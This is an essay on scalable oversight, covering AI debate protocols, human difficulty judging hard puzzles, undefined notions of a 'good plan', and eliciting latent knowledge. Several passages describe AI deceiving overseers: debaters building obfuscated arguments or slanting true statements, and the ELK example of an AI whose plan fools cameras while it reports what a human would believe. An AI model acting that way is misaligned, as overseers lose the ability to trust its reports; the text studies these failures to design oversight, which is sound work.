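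Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE this way. For example, suppose a procedure repeats a complicated step about a trillion times on a row of 40 switches. One debater, Alice, claims that it ends with every switch on, and the other, Bob, denies this. Alice has to write down the positions of all the switches at the halfway point. This splits her claim into two shorter ones, that the procedure leads from the start to those positions and from there to the end. Bob picks the one he considers false, and Alice gives the halfway positions for that part. After 40 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

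If Alice's original claim is true, she can give the true positions every time, and the single step left at the end will be correct. If her claim is false, at least one half must be false whatever positions she gives, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can therefore choose a false half every time until he reaches a single false step. The judge checks only the remaining step, and so reaches the right verdict on a computation that would take far too long to follow.

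### Twenty-three bits

The halving method still requires a judge who can follow the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of the debate the judge has to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest total number of bits the judge must read from the input and the transcript so that the honest side can always win.

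Their main tool is cross-examination. They write the function as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Say a hospital approves a migration only if a backup exists AND (the fallback works OR the old system stays on). In this case the backup exists, the fallback doesn't work and the old system stays on, so the correct answer is yes. Alice wants the judge to answer no. The debate goes as follows:

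1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. She claims 0 for the OR gate and 0 for the AND gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. He names the OR gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice, the two inputs of that gate (0 and 1) and Alice's claimed output (0). Since 0 OR 1 is 1, Alice loses.

Alice had to put a false value somewhere, though she could have chosen a different place. If every gate's output follows from its inputs, the final answer is correct, and Bob wins by pointing at that answer. If the correct answer had been no, Alice could have filled in every gate truthfully, and Bob would have had nothing to point at.

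Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, rounded up, and the judge then reads three more, so

debate query complexity ≤ log₂(circuit size) + 3.

For a circuit with a million gates, this gives 20 + 3 = 23 bits. A circuit with a billion billion gates needs only 63. The judge can't do much better, because someone who looks up *k* bits one after another has at most 2^*k* paths to follow, which limits how many different places could affect the verdict. A function that depends on all of a million input bits therefore needs at least 20 look-ups. The method also covers the halving debates above if one writes the judge's own procedure as a circuit and the debaters cross-examine each other about what the judge would have concluded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the functions decidable with a number of look-ups proportional to the logarithm of the input size are exactly those in PSPACE/poly,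 a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE.

If computation were what limited the hospital manager, this would be a very strong result, because twenty minutes is plenty of time to read 23 bits. But the theorem requires a fixed function that all parties know, and debaters with unlimited computing power. Real AI systems can't solve every problem in PSPACE, so they can't play these debates perfectly. For that reason, some safety researchers treat the theorems as analogies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models need as few look-ups as the theory predicts.

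The judge also needs one of the two debaters to argue for the truth. If Bob misses Alice's false gate, or chooses not to mention it, Alice wins. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes newer proofs that don't need an honest debater, as long as the computation's result would stay the same even if a small share of the answers it gets from the human or database were wrong.

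### Obfuscated arguments

When debaters are limited rather than perfect, a liar may be able to build an argument whose flaw the honest opponent can't find, even though both know it is there.

The usual example is that we can quickly show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors of such numbers is much harder, and no published method can do it in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number with 600 digits.

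Now suppose that Alice claims such a number is prime. She divides all the smaller candidates into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that she is lying, but the rules require him to pick the range that contains a factor, and he can't tell which one does. He guesses, Alice splits that range into ten more, and he has to guess again. They almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, so the judge confirms this and rules for Alice. The original question was easy for both debaters, but Alice broke it into questions that neither could answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also occur in practice, citing Beth Barnes's 2020 report that they had arisen naturally in work on debate.

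An earlier solution, from 2024, makes the debater write out the entire argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. For software, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can then win, but much of the advantage of debate was that nobody had to write all this down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate keeps the short format but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each of them is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to the size of his error. They repeat this with the smaller claim she picked, and a person judges the last one.

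This removes most of what Alice could gain by bluffing. Say she makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same one level down, he will be off by about one point. She can't reliably beat his estimates without knowing where the flaw is. The proof shows that Bob can always find good enough estimates without much more computing power than Alice has, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts.

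To win, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her own breakdown, and the breakdown must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, a breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

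Plans are a harder case, because usually every step has to work. If Alice repeatedly halves a 64-step plan until she reaches single steps, she needs six levels, with ρ = 2 at each. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, which is 1/2^7, or 1/128, for this plan. For a plan with 1,024 steps it is 1/2,048. Her guaranteed payoff is inversely proportional to the length of the plan, so Bob needs more computation to make his estimates correspondingly more accurate for longer plans.

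When no stable breakdown exists, the protocol rejects the argument even if it is true. An honest Bob still does well on average against false arguments, so the drawback is that the protocol can reject good plans that depend on many delicate steps. The current definition of stability replaces a faulty one in the 2025 preprint, which left an error in the main theorem until three of the current authors found and fixed it.

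### A correct verdict can still mislead

All of these results concern the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater who wins honestly can still choose which true things to say, in what order and with what emphasis. In their example, a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater can prove that it is by picking evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about who is to blame, which nobody had asked about and the opponent had no reason to contest.

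Holland and colleagues work this out for a version of debate in which the debater reports probabilities and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. If the reports lean slightly in one direction, each is still accurate enough to escape a challenge, and the debater wins about as often as before. But the lean carries information, which builds up over a long debate. As a partial remedy, they propose letting the opponent also challenge a lean that persists over many reports. This catches smaller biases than checking reports one by one, but it makes more work for the judge and covers only the strategy they studied. So debate could in principle settle whether the hospital plan meets its stated goal and still leave the manager with a slanted picture of the alternatives.

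### What both camps take for granted

Optimists and pessimists disagree about how hard an answer is to compute, but both start from a question that already has one. The debate query theorem starts with a fixed function that the judge and both debaters know. Gumbau Mezquita treats safety as a given set of acceptable behaviours and asks whether an algorithm can recognise them. Whether a program halts is well defined even when nobody can find out. Wei's first condition comes closest to making the assumption explicit, since it requires everyone to agree on what a good solution is. None of these arguments depends on whether "is this a good plan?" already has an answer.

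The theorems also don't account for human error. In prover-estimator debate, human judgement is an "oracle", a source that anyone can consult and whose answers count as the truth. Holland and colleagues allow the oracle to answer at random, but they still measure a debater's accuracy against its answers. This is reasonable if the debate ends on a question like which version of a library is installed. But a debate about the hospital plan might end on whether it is acceptable that "amendment metadata is not retained". The manager, who has never thought about audit trails, says yes, and the theorem treats that answer as correct.

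## Do people fail where the computation is hard?

When every fact is on the screen, people fail more often on puzzles that computers have to work harder to solve. The best evidence comes from researchers at the University of Melbourne, who give volunteers small versions of NP-complete problems. But the difficulty comes from the details of each puzzle, which the complexity class doesn't capture. Also, nearly all the volunteers had to find an answer rather than review someone else's.

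### Near misses

One of these problems is the knapsack problem. You have some items, each with a weight and a value, and must decide whether any selection of them reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Yadav, Sardina and colleagues (2018), in *Phase transition in the knapsack problem*, illustrate it with four items. A weighs 2 and is worth 3, B weighs 5 and is worth 2, C weighs 8 and is worth 6, and D weighs 4 and is worth 9. If the weight limit is 10, the best selection is A and D, which is worth 12. How hard the question is then depends on the target:

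| Target value | Selections that reach it | Distance from the best value (12), as a share of the total value (20) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | none | 0.05 |
| 20 | none | 0.40 |

A target of 3 is easy because almost any selection works. A target of 20 is also easy, because reaching it would take all four items, and they weigh 19. A target of 13 is harder because you have to work through several selections before you can safely say no. For example, A and D fit but are worth only 12, and adding B raises the value to 14 but brings the weight to 11, just over the limit.

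Constrainedness is how demanding the requirements are compared with what is available. In the knapsack problem, one measure of it is the target divided by the total value of the items. Among randomly generated puzzles, nearly all the loosely constrained ones have a solution, but as constrainedness increases, the share with a solution drops fairly suddenly to almost none. Algorithms take longest, on average, near the threshold where half of the puzzles have a solution. In these experiments, puzzles near this threshold have high typical-case complexity, and those far from it have low.

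That is still an average over many random puzzles. For a single puzzle, the Melbourne researchers use "instance complexity", which is the distance in the last column of the table. The name is confusing because a smaller number means a harder puzzle. Calculating instance complexity requires solving the puzzle first.

Yadav and colleagues found early signs that the threshold matters for people too. Volunteers packing a ten-item knapsack paused longest between moves when the question of whether they could still improve their selection was close to the threshold.

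### Routes, light bulbs and knapsacks

*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc et al., 2022) tested this on three NP-complete problems. In the travelling salesperson puzzle, people saw a map of cities and had to say whether any route through all of them was shorter than a given length. In the satisfiability puzzle, five switches controlled a set of light bulbs. Each bulb depended on three of the switches and lit up if at least one was in the right position for that bulb, and people had to say whether all the bulbs could be on at once. The data for the third problem, the knapsack problem, came from an earlier experiment.

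| Puzzle | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Differences in accuracy explained by instance complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesperson | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 74% |
| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 17% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 47% |

Guessing would give 50%. The researchers used pilot tests to adjust the sizes and time limits of the first two puzzles until people got about 85% right, so the similar averages don't show that the puzzles are equally hard. Comparing different instances of the same puzzle is more useful.

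People did worse near the threshold on all three. The odds of a correct answer were about eight times lower there for routes, five times lower for light bulbs and four times lower for knapsacks. Someone who gets 95% of the easy instances right would therefore get about 70%, 80% and 83% of the hard ones right. People made more mistakes near the threshold even though they spent about 5 seconds longer on routes and 16 seconds longer on light bulbs. Most of this extra time comes from the comparison with loosely constrained puzzles, where people could stop as soon as they found a solution.

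Each additional light bulb added roughly two seconds to the time people took, but the number of bulbs had no significant effect on accuracy. People got puzzles with 35 bulbs right about as often as puzzles with 10, and did worst on the ones with 24, which were near the threshold. If plans are like these puzzles, a longer plan takes longer to read but isn't necessarily harder to judge.

Instance complexity explains much less for the light bulbs than for the other puzzles, partly because every solvable light-bulb puzzle has a distance of 0, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them. There may also be something different about how people handle logical constraints. Cheyette, Chen and colleagues write in *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* that it is "poorly understood" how people, with their limited working memory, solve problems with interlocking constraints.

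All three problems are NP-complete, so the worst-case class can't explain why people solve one instance and fail another. The number of possible answers doesn't explain much either. The light bulbs have only 32 possible settings, while 20 cities allow more than 10^16 routes, yet people judged the routes about as accurately in roughly half the time. This is probably because they can see roughly where a short route has to go. According to UC Irvine's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), people can draw routes within 10% of the shortest length through as many as 120 points, in time that grows only in proportion to the number of points.

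Twenty people who solved knapsack puzzles in a brain scanner did equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no" (Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski, 2024, *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*). They answered 78% correctly and again did worse near the threshold. The researchers had expected no difference between "yes" and "no" puzzles, because the asymmetry between these answers in NP problems concerns checking a proof, and the participants had to find the answer themselves.

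### When the obvious method fails

Another way to score a knapsack puzzle is by how far the obvious method, called the greedy method, falls short of the best selection. This method takes items in order of value per unit of weight, skipping any that don't fit. In the four-item example, the order is D, A, C, B. With a weight limit of 10, the method gives A and D, which is the best selection. With a limit of 12, it gives A, B and D, worth 14, but C and D together weigh exactly 12 and are worth 15.

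The "Sahni-k" score is the number of items you have to put in the knapsack before the greedy method will complete the best selection. It is 0 when the limit is 10. When the limit is 12, it is 1, because if you put C in first, the greedy method adds D and finishes correctly.

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack puzzles and found that they succeeded less often when Sahni-k was higher. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, found the same with 40 people and Sahni-k scores from 0 to 4. Each extra point cut the odds of a correct answer by about 43%. They also tried two measures based on how other algorithms work, including the effort a general-purpose solver needs, but these often had little simple correlation with human performance. Sahni-k probably does better because people start greedily. In Murawski and Bossaerts'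 experiment, the first items people added tended to have the most value per unit of weight. So people have trouble where their own method stops working, which isn't always where a computer has trouble.

People who miss the best answer often find one that is nearly as good. Only 37% of the attempts in that experiment found the best selection, but the average attempt reached 97.4% of the best possible value, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random. People even came closer to the best value on the puzzles they solved less often. A manager loses little by approving a budget worth 97% of the best one, but a staff rota fails if it leaves any part of Sunday night uncovered.

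More effort may not help much. Bowman and colleagues gave volunteers three stimulants that some students and employees take as "smart drugs". On two of them, people spent clearly more time and made more moves than on a placebo, but they found the best selection no more often. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones without it. This suggests that people weren't limited by their willingness to work. However, the drugs also made them search less systematically, which could have cancelled out the benefit of extra effort.

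*Carsten Murawski's research overview* (2026) describes three newer experiments. In one from 2025, people's answers were further from the best one on problems that are harder to approximate in theory, so rules of thumb don't always get people close to the best answer. In another, people updated their beliefs less accurately when the update took more computation. In the third, people estimated how well they had done, and they gave lower estimates on the harder problems, where they had done worse. If reviewers can also sense when a question is too hard for them, they can send the plan back, as optimists suggest.

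Stress and memory load matter too. People who had a strong hormonal response to stress, or who had to hold other things in memory, made worse decisions on both easy and hard knapsack puzzles. A manager approving a migration under pressure might therefore miss even flaws that take very little computation to find.

### People who judge finished answers

In all of these experiments people had to solve a puzzle, while a plan reviewer starts with someone else's solution. Few experiments test how well people check given solutions to formally hard problems. Most of those use travelling salesperson routes, and Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues (2022) call even that research "very limited" in *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem*.

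In one study, 120 people looked at four finished routes through the same 30 to 70 points and tried to pick the shortest. They chose correctly 47% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and the number of points made little difference. Comparing the routes is computationally easy, since it only takes adding up at most 280 distances, while finding the shortest possible route is NP-hard. But the volunteers weren't given the distances and judged by eye. The drawings did contain enough information to pick the shortest route, since a simple statistical model could identify it reliably from the area it enclosed, the number of crossings and how much its distances varied.

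These results do not establish that people are better at finding routes than at judging them. A drawn route counts as good if it is close to the shortest, while choosing the second-shortest of four counts as a failure even if the difference is tiny. Kyritsis and colleagues also asked people to work quickly, and they suspect that the online setting added noise and that none of the four routes looked very good.

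People seem to rely on visual shortcuts. In *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, MacGregor (2017) gave 20 people ten seconds to compare two routes of almost the same length. When only one route crossed itself, people judged it longer 66% of the time, although it was nearly always slightly shorter. The shortcut is sensible because removing a crossing always shortens a route, but a route with a crossing can still be shorter than a different route without one. People used area less consistently. MacGregor's volunteers tended to think that the route enclosing the smaller area was shorter, while volunteers in a study by Kyritsis and colleagues tended to choose the one enclosing the larger area.

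The credit-card experiment in Murawski's overview is closer to an everyday review. People had to choose the better of two cards with features taken from real products, and in the more difficult cases they did almost no better than chance. According to Murawski, neither inattention nor a lack of financial literacy explains this. So people can fail at the computation even when someone has narrowed the choice to two options and shown them all the terms.

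How a solution looks also affects how easy people think it is to understand. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, showed 73 people pairs of equally good ways to pack items into bins. People tended to prefer packings that were close to what a greedy method would produce, had simple contents in each bin and listed bins and items in order of size. Sorting had the largest effect, although it changes only the display. Together, the three properties explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices. The experiment did not test whether people understood the packings they preferred any better. Pegler and colleagues leave for future work whether people can find errors in such solutions or confirm that they meet the constraints, which reviewers most need to do.

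### Timetables, routes and budgets

Some real reviews resemble these puzzles. Murawski and Bossaerts mention budgeting, time management, logistics and investment portfolios as versions of the knapsack problem, and Pegler and colleagues add assigning patients to nurses. In each case, many options draw on the same limited money, time or space, and people can write down most of the rules. Computation could well be the limit on how well people review a school timetable, a delivery schedule or a capital budget.

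Even then, the difficulty depends on what the reviewer asks. Suppose the hospital's AI system also writes a staff rota for the migration weekend. The manager can easily check that it covers every shift and gives everyone enough rest by going through it line by line. But the AI may also report that no rota can cover Sunday night without expensive agency technicians. To check this, the manager would have to rule out every rota that uses only the hospital's own staff. This is hardest when there are almost enough technicians. If there are far too few, the manager can confirm the claim by counting them.

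Software can often take over this part of the review. Franco and colleagues used standard programs to find the exact answers to puzzles that people got wrong, and the same kind of program can search for a better rota. Larger problems could still be too hard for the software. It's also unclear how often real rotas and budgets fall near the threshold, since the experiments used random puzzles of a fixed size. The manager would still have to notice if the rules left out something important, such as the fact that the only technician who knows the old database is on holiday. The volunteers didn't have to check for missing rules, because the researchers had put every rule on the screen.

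## Is "is this a good plan?" a computational problem at all?

Complexity classes such as P, NP and PSPACE apply only to questions with a definite answer for every possible input. Participants in the Melbourne knapsack research had a question like this, and they knew what counted as a right answer because a selection of items either reached the target or didn't. Nobody has defined "is this a good plan?" that way. If it isn't a decision problem, we can't use theorems about those classes to determine how hard it is.

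### Choosing a refrigerator

AI safety researchers argued about this in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post by John Wentworth. Wentworth wanted to explain why he and Paul Christiano expect such different results from handing AI safety research to AI systems. He guessed that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check. Some commenters thought this misdescribed Christiano's view, and Christiano didn't join the discussion.

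One commenter imagined a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by the shopper's own long-term values. To show that this problem is in NP, the shopper would need to write down a circuit of logic gates that tests whether a given refrigerator is the best choice, but the shopper has no idea how to do that. Putting a perfect simulation of the shopper inside the circuit wouldn't help, because what people say they want and what they choose can both differ from what they value in the long run. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help either, because it would have to start from assumptions about the shopper's values, and the shopper doesn't understand those values well enough to tell which assumptions are right.

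The commenter concluded that most real-world problems are outside NP. Another commenter replied that this mixes up two meanings of "problem". Counting the settings that make a logical formula true is probably outside NP too, but anyone can describe a slow method, which is to try every setting and count. Nobody can describe any method for choosing the best refrigerator, however slow. If someone could write down a score for refrigerators that was quick to compute, the problem would be in P, because a shopper with 20 refrigerators to choose from could compute 20 scores and pick the highest. So the task is outside NP only because nobody has written it as a formal problem, not because of how much computation it needs. A third commenter made the same point about checking in general, saying that we have enough computing power but no idea how to check.

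This reply means that optimists can't use NP to show that good plans are easy to recognise, and pessimists can't use co-NP or PSPACE to show that they are hard to recognise. Unlike the question of whether a plan is good, the halting problem, which is the counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, is well defined, so it is a different kind of obstacle.

Not every example in the thread has this obstacle. In one, 100 workers each make one part of a product, which fails if any part is faulty. After a failure, the worker who made the backup yellow connector wants to know whether it was faulty. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the product fails 63% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that the connector was faulty only from 1% to 1.6%. The worker's question is well defined, but answering it takes more evidence, which the company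 could get by taking the product apart.

### Writing the question down

Defining "good" turns checking a plan into plan evaluation, so all the earlier results apply, but the definition can omit something important. Suppose the hospital says that a good migration transfers every record, keeps the system offline for less than 12 hours and stays within budget. The plan that loses the amendment history could meet all three requirements. The hospital could add a fourth, but only if someone there already had the idea of an audit trail. Writing requirements is also a lot of work. A commenter who considered outsourcing part of an app thought that stating exactly what the code should do, in a language that a verification tool accepts, would take at least as long as writing the code.

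The hospital could instead define a good plan as one that the manager approves. The question would then have a definite answer for every plan, but the manager could never be wrong, so no review could fail.

A better definition might be a plan that the manager would approve after learning everything relevant and thinking it over. This allows for mistakes, but nobody can write it as a program. Theorists can at most treat it as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works, and some of their best-known theorems fail for black boxes. One is IP = PSPACE, which means that an all-powerful but untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof translates the steps of a computation into algebra, which isn't possible for steps hidden inside a box. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that the theorem fails for almost all random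 black boxes.

Complexity theory can measure how hard it is to check a plan against requirements that someone has stated exactly, but not how hard it is to find the right requirements or how much harm a plan can do while meeting them.

### Flaws that buyers don't look for

Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched a random thing in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the sink, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for the flaw when he bought the product, so it didn't affect his choice, and the manufacturer had little reason to fix it.

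One of Wentworth's examples is a desk, chair and screen that hold his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without noticing, and when his neck hurts later, he has to investigate to find out why. This is partly a failure of attention, since he knows what an awkward angle is. Someone who had never heard that posture can cause pain would be missing a concept, and might spend years attributing the pain to something else, such as a pillow.

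Nobody in the thread had counted how often products have such flaws, and testing the claim would mean researching many products in depth. One commenter had the opposite impression, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever features. The commenter also pointed out that anyone with enough time could improve almost any product, and that a buyer with an hour to spare can sensibly ignore flaws that would take weeks to find.

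Wentworth and Christiano looked closely at one product, the portable air conditioner. A single-hose unit blows hot air out of the house, and warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps to replace it, which engineers call infiltration. A second hose largely avoids this problem by drawing the air the unit needs directly from outdoors. A buyer standing in front of a single-hose unit feels cold air and has no reason to think about the warm air leaking in elsewhere.

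They disagreed about how much this matters. Christiano expected a single-hose unit to be 25–30% less efficient on a fairly hot day, while Wentworth expected the second hose to roughly double the cooling. Wentworth recorded his prediction in *Preregistration* (2022) before testing a unit. The official efficiency ratings supported a gap of 20–30%. However, according to *Preregistration*, 80% of the weight in those ratings goes to conditions where the outdoor and indoor temperatures differ by only 3°F, so warm air leaking in hardly matters. The leak matters much more on the hot days when people most need the machine. A buyer who compared the ratings carefully would still have underestimated the problem.

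Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that both of them had been wrong. By the measure he had chosen in advance, the second hose helped much less than either had expected, but that measure mostly didn't reflect what he wanted to know. A correction that used a control test as the baseline gave 2.6°F of cooling with one hose and 5.1°F with two, close to Wentworth's estimate. This is weaker evidence because he hadn't planned the correction in advance. So people with the right concept can still choose the wrong test, though they at least know what to test for. One commenter doubted that the dispute had much bearing on AI at all.

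### The refrigerant that passed its tests

In the 1920s, household refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide, ammonia and methyl chloride. All three are toxic, the last two can burn, and leaks killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and colleagues, working for General Motors, made a replacement, dichlorodifluoromethane, which was the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful of it in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable.

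The tests for toxicity and flammability gave the right answers, and repeating them more carefully would have given the same ones. The harm came from a process that nobody had described. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from much of that light:

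Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom that goes into the first reaction comes out of the second and can destroy more ozone. A single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also allowed them to reach the ozone layer.

To object in 1930, a reviewer would have had to suspect that a nearly inert gas could become destructive many kilometres up, and that a small amount could do great damage. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer that same year, and it involved only oxygen. Even after finding CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, James Lovelock and colleagues wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger to the ozone layer a year later. By then, factories were making roughly 800,000 tonnes of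 the two main CFCs a year.

In 1930, no expert could have explained what chlorine does to ozone. A reviewer could have read "the gas will reach the stratosphere" and still seen nothing wrong, and consulting more experts wouldn't have helped. The hospital's omissions were different. The label printers were a known kind of effect that someone left out of the model, and a records specialist down the corridor could have told the manager about the missing audit trail.

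Unlimited computing power might have helped. Physicists already had the basic equations of quantum mechanics, which determine how atoms react, so a computer with that power could in principle have simulated the whole atmosphere. The reviewer could then have asked whether more people would get skin cancer, without knowing anything about chlorine. But someone would still have had to include the stratosphere in the simulation and think to ask about skin cancer in a review of refrigerators.

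The CFC case shows that a careful review can fail because the reviewers lack a concept they need. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because people remember the case for how badly it went. Approving CFCs may even have been reasonable in 1930, given that the alternative refrigerants were killing people in their homes.

### When only the planner has the concept

A reviewer who can't follow how a plan works might judge it by its predicted results instead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this can fail. Developers train an AI system to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions with good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. In the paper's main example, an AI controls a vault that holds a diamond, and a plan might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake. The predicted video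 looks fine, although the AI may have the information that the diamond is gone.

The developers would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They could train it to answer such questions using cases where people know the truth. But the AI could get all of those cases right either by reporting what it knows or by working out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reporting that. The two methods give different answers only when the cameras fool people, and in those cases people can't mark the answers correctly. Training therefore doesn't clearly favor the honest method.

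The problem is harder if the AI's concepts don't match ours. It might represent the vault without anything that corresponds to "diamond", so an honest answer would require translation, and people couldn't easily tell a good translation from a bad one. But the basic problem doesn't depend on this mismatch. Christiano and colleagues consider cases where the AI knows the answer in the relevant sense, and it is still unclear how to get the AI to report what it knows.

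Friedl et al. (2026) have since defined the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can observe, what it decides and what its decisions affect. Their definition can make "does the AI honestly report its belief about this hidden fact?" an exact question, even though nobody has an exact definition of a good plan.

A solution would help the hospital manager a lot. If the manager asked whether the fallback had ever run on real data, the AI would have to say that it hadn't. But the manager wouldn't think to ask about the amendment history. The manager could ask, "Is there anything else I would want to know?", but the AI would then have to judge what matters to the manager, which is as undefined as "the best refrigerator".

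### Easier doesn't mean easy

Several commenters thought Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. Optimists say that checking is easier than making, which can be true even when both are very hard. One commenter said that hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against this claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. The CFC case doesn't refute the claim, because chemists in 1930 could neither see the danger to the ozone layer nor deliberately design a gas to avoid it.

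A reviewer still has to decide whether to approve the plan, and being better at checking plans than at writing them may not be enough. Wentworth replied that handing over safety research fails if even one property is both hard to check and necessary for survival. Possible examples he gave include whether an AI system is strategically deceiving people and whether its idea of "human" carries over to new situations as ours does. Another participant answered that people can detect some of the many forms of deception, and that developers who find it can stop and change how they train their systems.

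Commenters also pointed out that people can judge things they couldn't make. They can tell whether a chair is comfortable, a bottle leaks or a pepper grinder works. Wentworth agreed that these properties are easy to check, but said that not everything that matters to us is. A refrigerator that used CFCs would have passed any test a household was likely to think of, because it kept milk cold and didn't poison anyone.

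Quick feedback makes some work much safer to delegate. One commenter gave mathematical proofs and software with good tests as examples. Another, with 45 years in software and hardware engineering, replied by listing technologies whose problems people recognised only after release, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil.

The reviewer can also demand an explanation or refuse the plan. One commenter divided hard-to-check work into cases where the reviewer is unsure, and so can ask for an explanation, and cases where the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. The commenter thought only the second kind was dangerous and that it would be rare with a good reviewer. But missing concepts usually lead to the second kind, because a reviewer who lacks the concept has nothing to feel unsure about. If a reviewer in 1930 had asked why the gas was safe, Midgley could have given a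 clear and honest explanation that left out the ozone layer.

However, a reviewer can sometimes refuse a plan without being able to name the harm. A reviewer applying a rule against releasing large amounts of any gas that doesn't break down would have flagged CFCs in 1930 without knowing any ozone chemistry. They would have needed only the more general ideas of persistence and irreversibility. But a strict version of the rule would have kept sulphur dioxide in people's kitchens for longer. A milder version might have allowed CFCs while limiting how much escaped.

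### Getting a critic to supply the concept

If the reviewer lacks a concept, an AI critic might have it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on mathematics questions that may be too hard for people to mark. Eight language models wrote questions for each other, answered them and criticised the answers. A critic had to support its claim with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a faulty step, that a judge could check by reading a small part of the answer. Other models judged these claims first, and people decided the claims on which those models disagreed. The resulting rankings were stable and correlated with the models' scores on conventional tests.

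An answer counted as correct if no critic could establish an error or a serious gap. Critics could also object that an answer was too obscure to check, and the answer lost if the judges agreed. This rule formalizes a reviewer's right to refuse unclear work.

Marro and colleagues say that their method works best in fields where wrong answers have witnesses that people can check locally, and that subjective evaluation may not be such a field. After 1974, a critic of CFCs could have pointed to two reactions that chemists can measure in a laboratory. A critic of the hospital plan could quote the line about amendment metadata, but would also have to explain why it matters, and the manager would have to judge that explanation too.

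The method also lets critics object that a question is ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. If the judges agree, the researchers drop the question. They would probably have to drop "Is this a good plan?", but the hospital manager still has to decide by the weekend.

### How much a checker needs to know

Some researchers argue that checking an AI's work often requires nearly the same competence as doing it. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) makes this argument about university mathematics, where students increasingly have AI systems do their calculations. It distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer without redoing the work, from unbounded checks, which have no simple test.

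Checking an eigenvector takes a limited amount of work. An eigenvector of a matrix is a non-zero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Suppose an AI says (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying gives (3, 3), which is three times (1, 1), so the claim is correct. A student can confirm this without knowing how to find eigenvectors. But if the AI says a population will grow exponentially, the student has to decide whether a model in which growth slows down would fit better. The student can't decide that by substitution, and needs to know something about populations as well as equations. Osano thinks this kind of check can take more competence than doing the work, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

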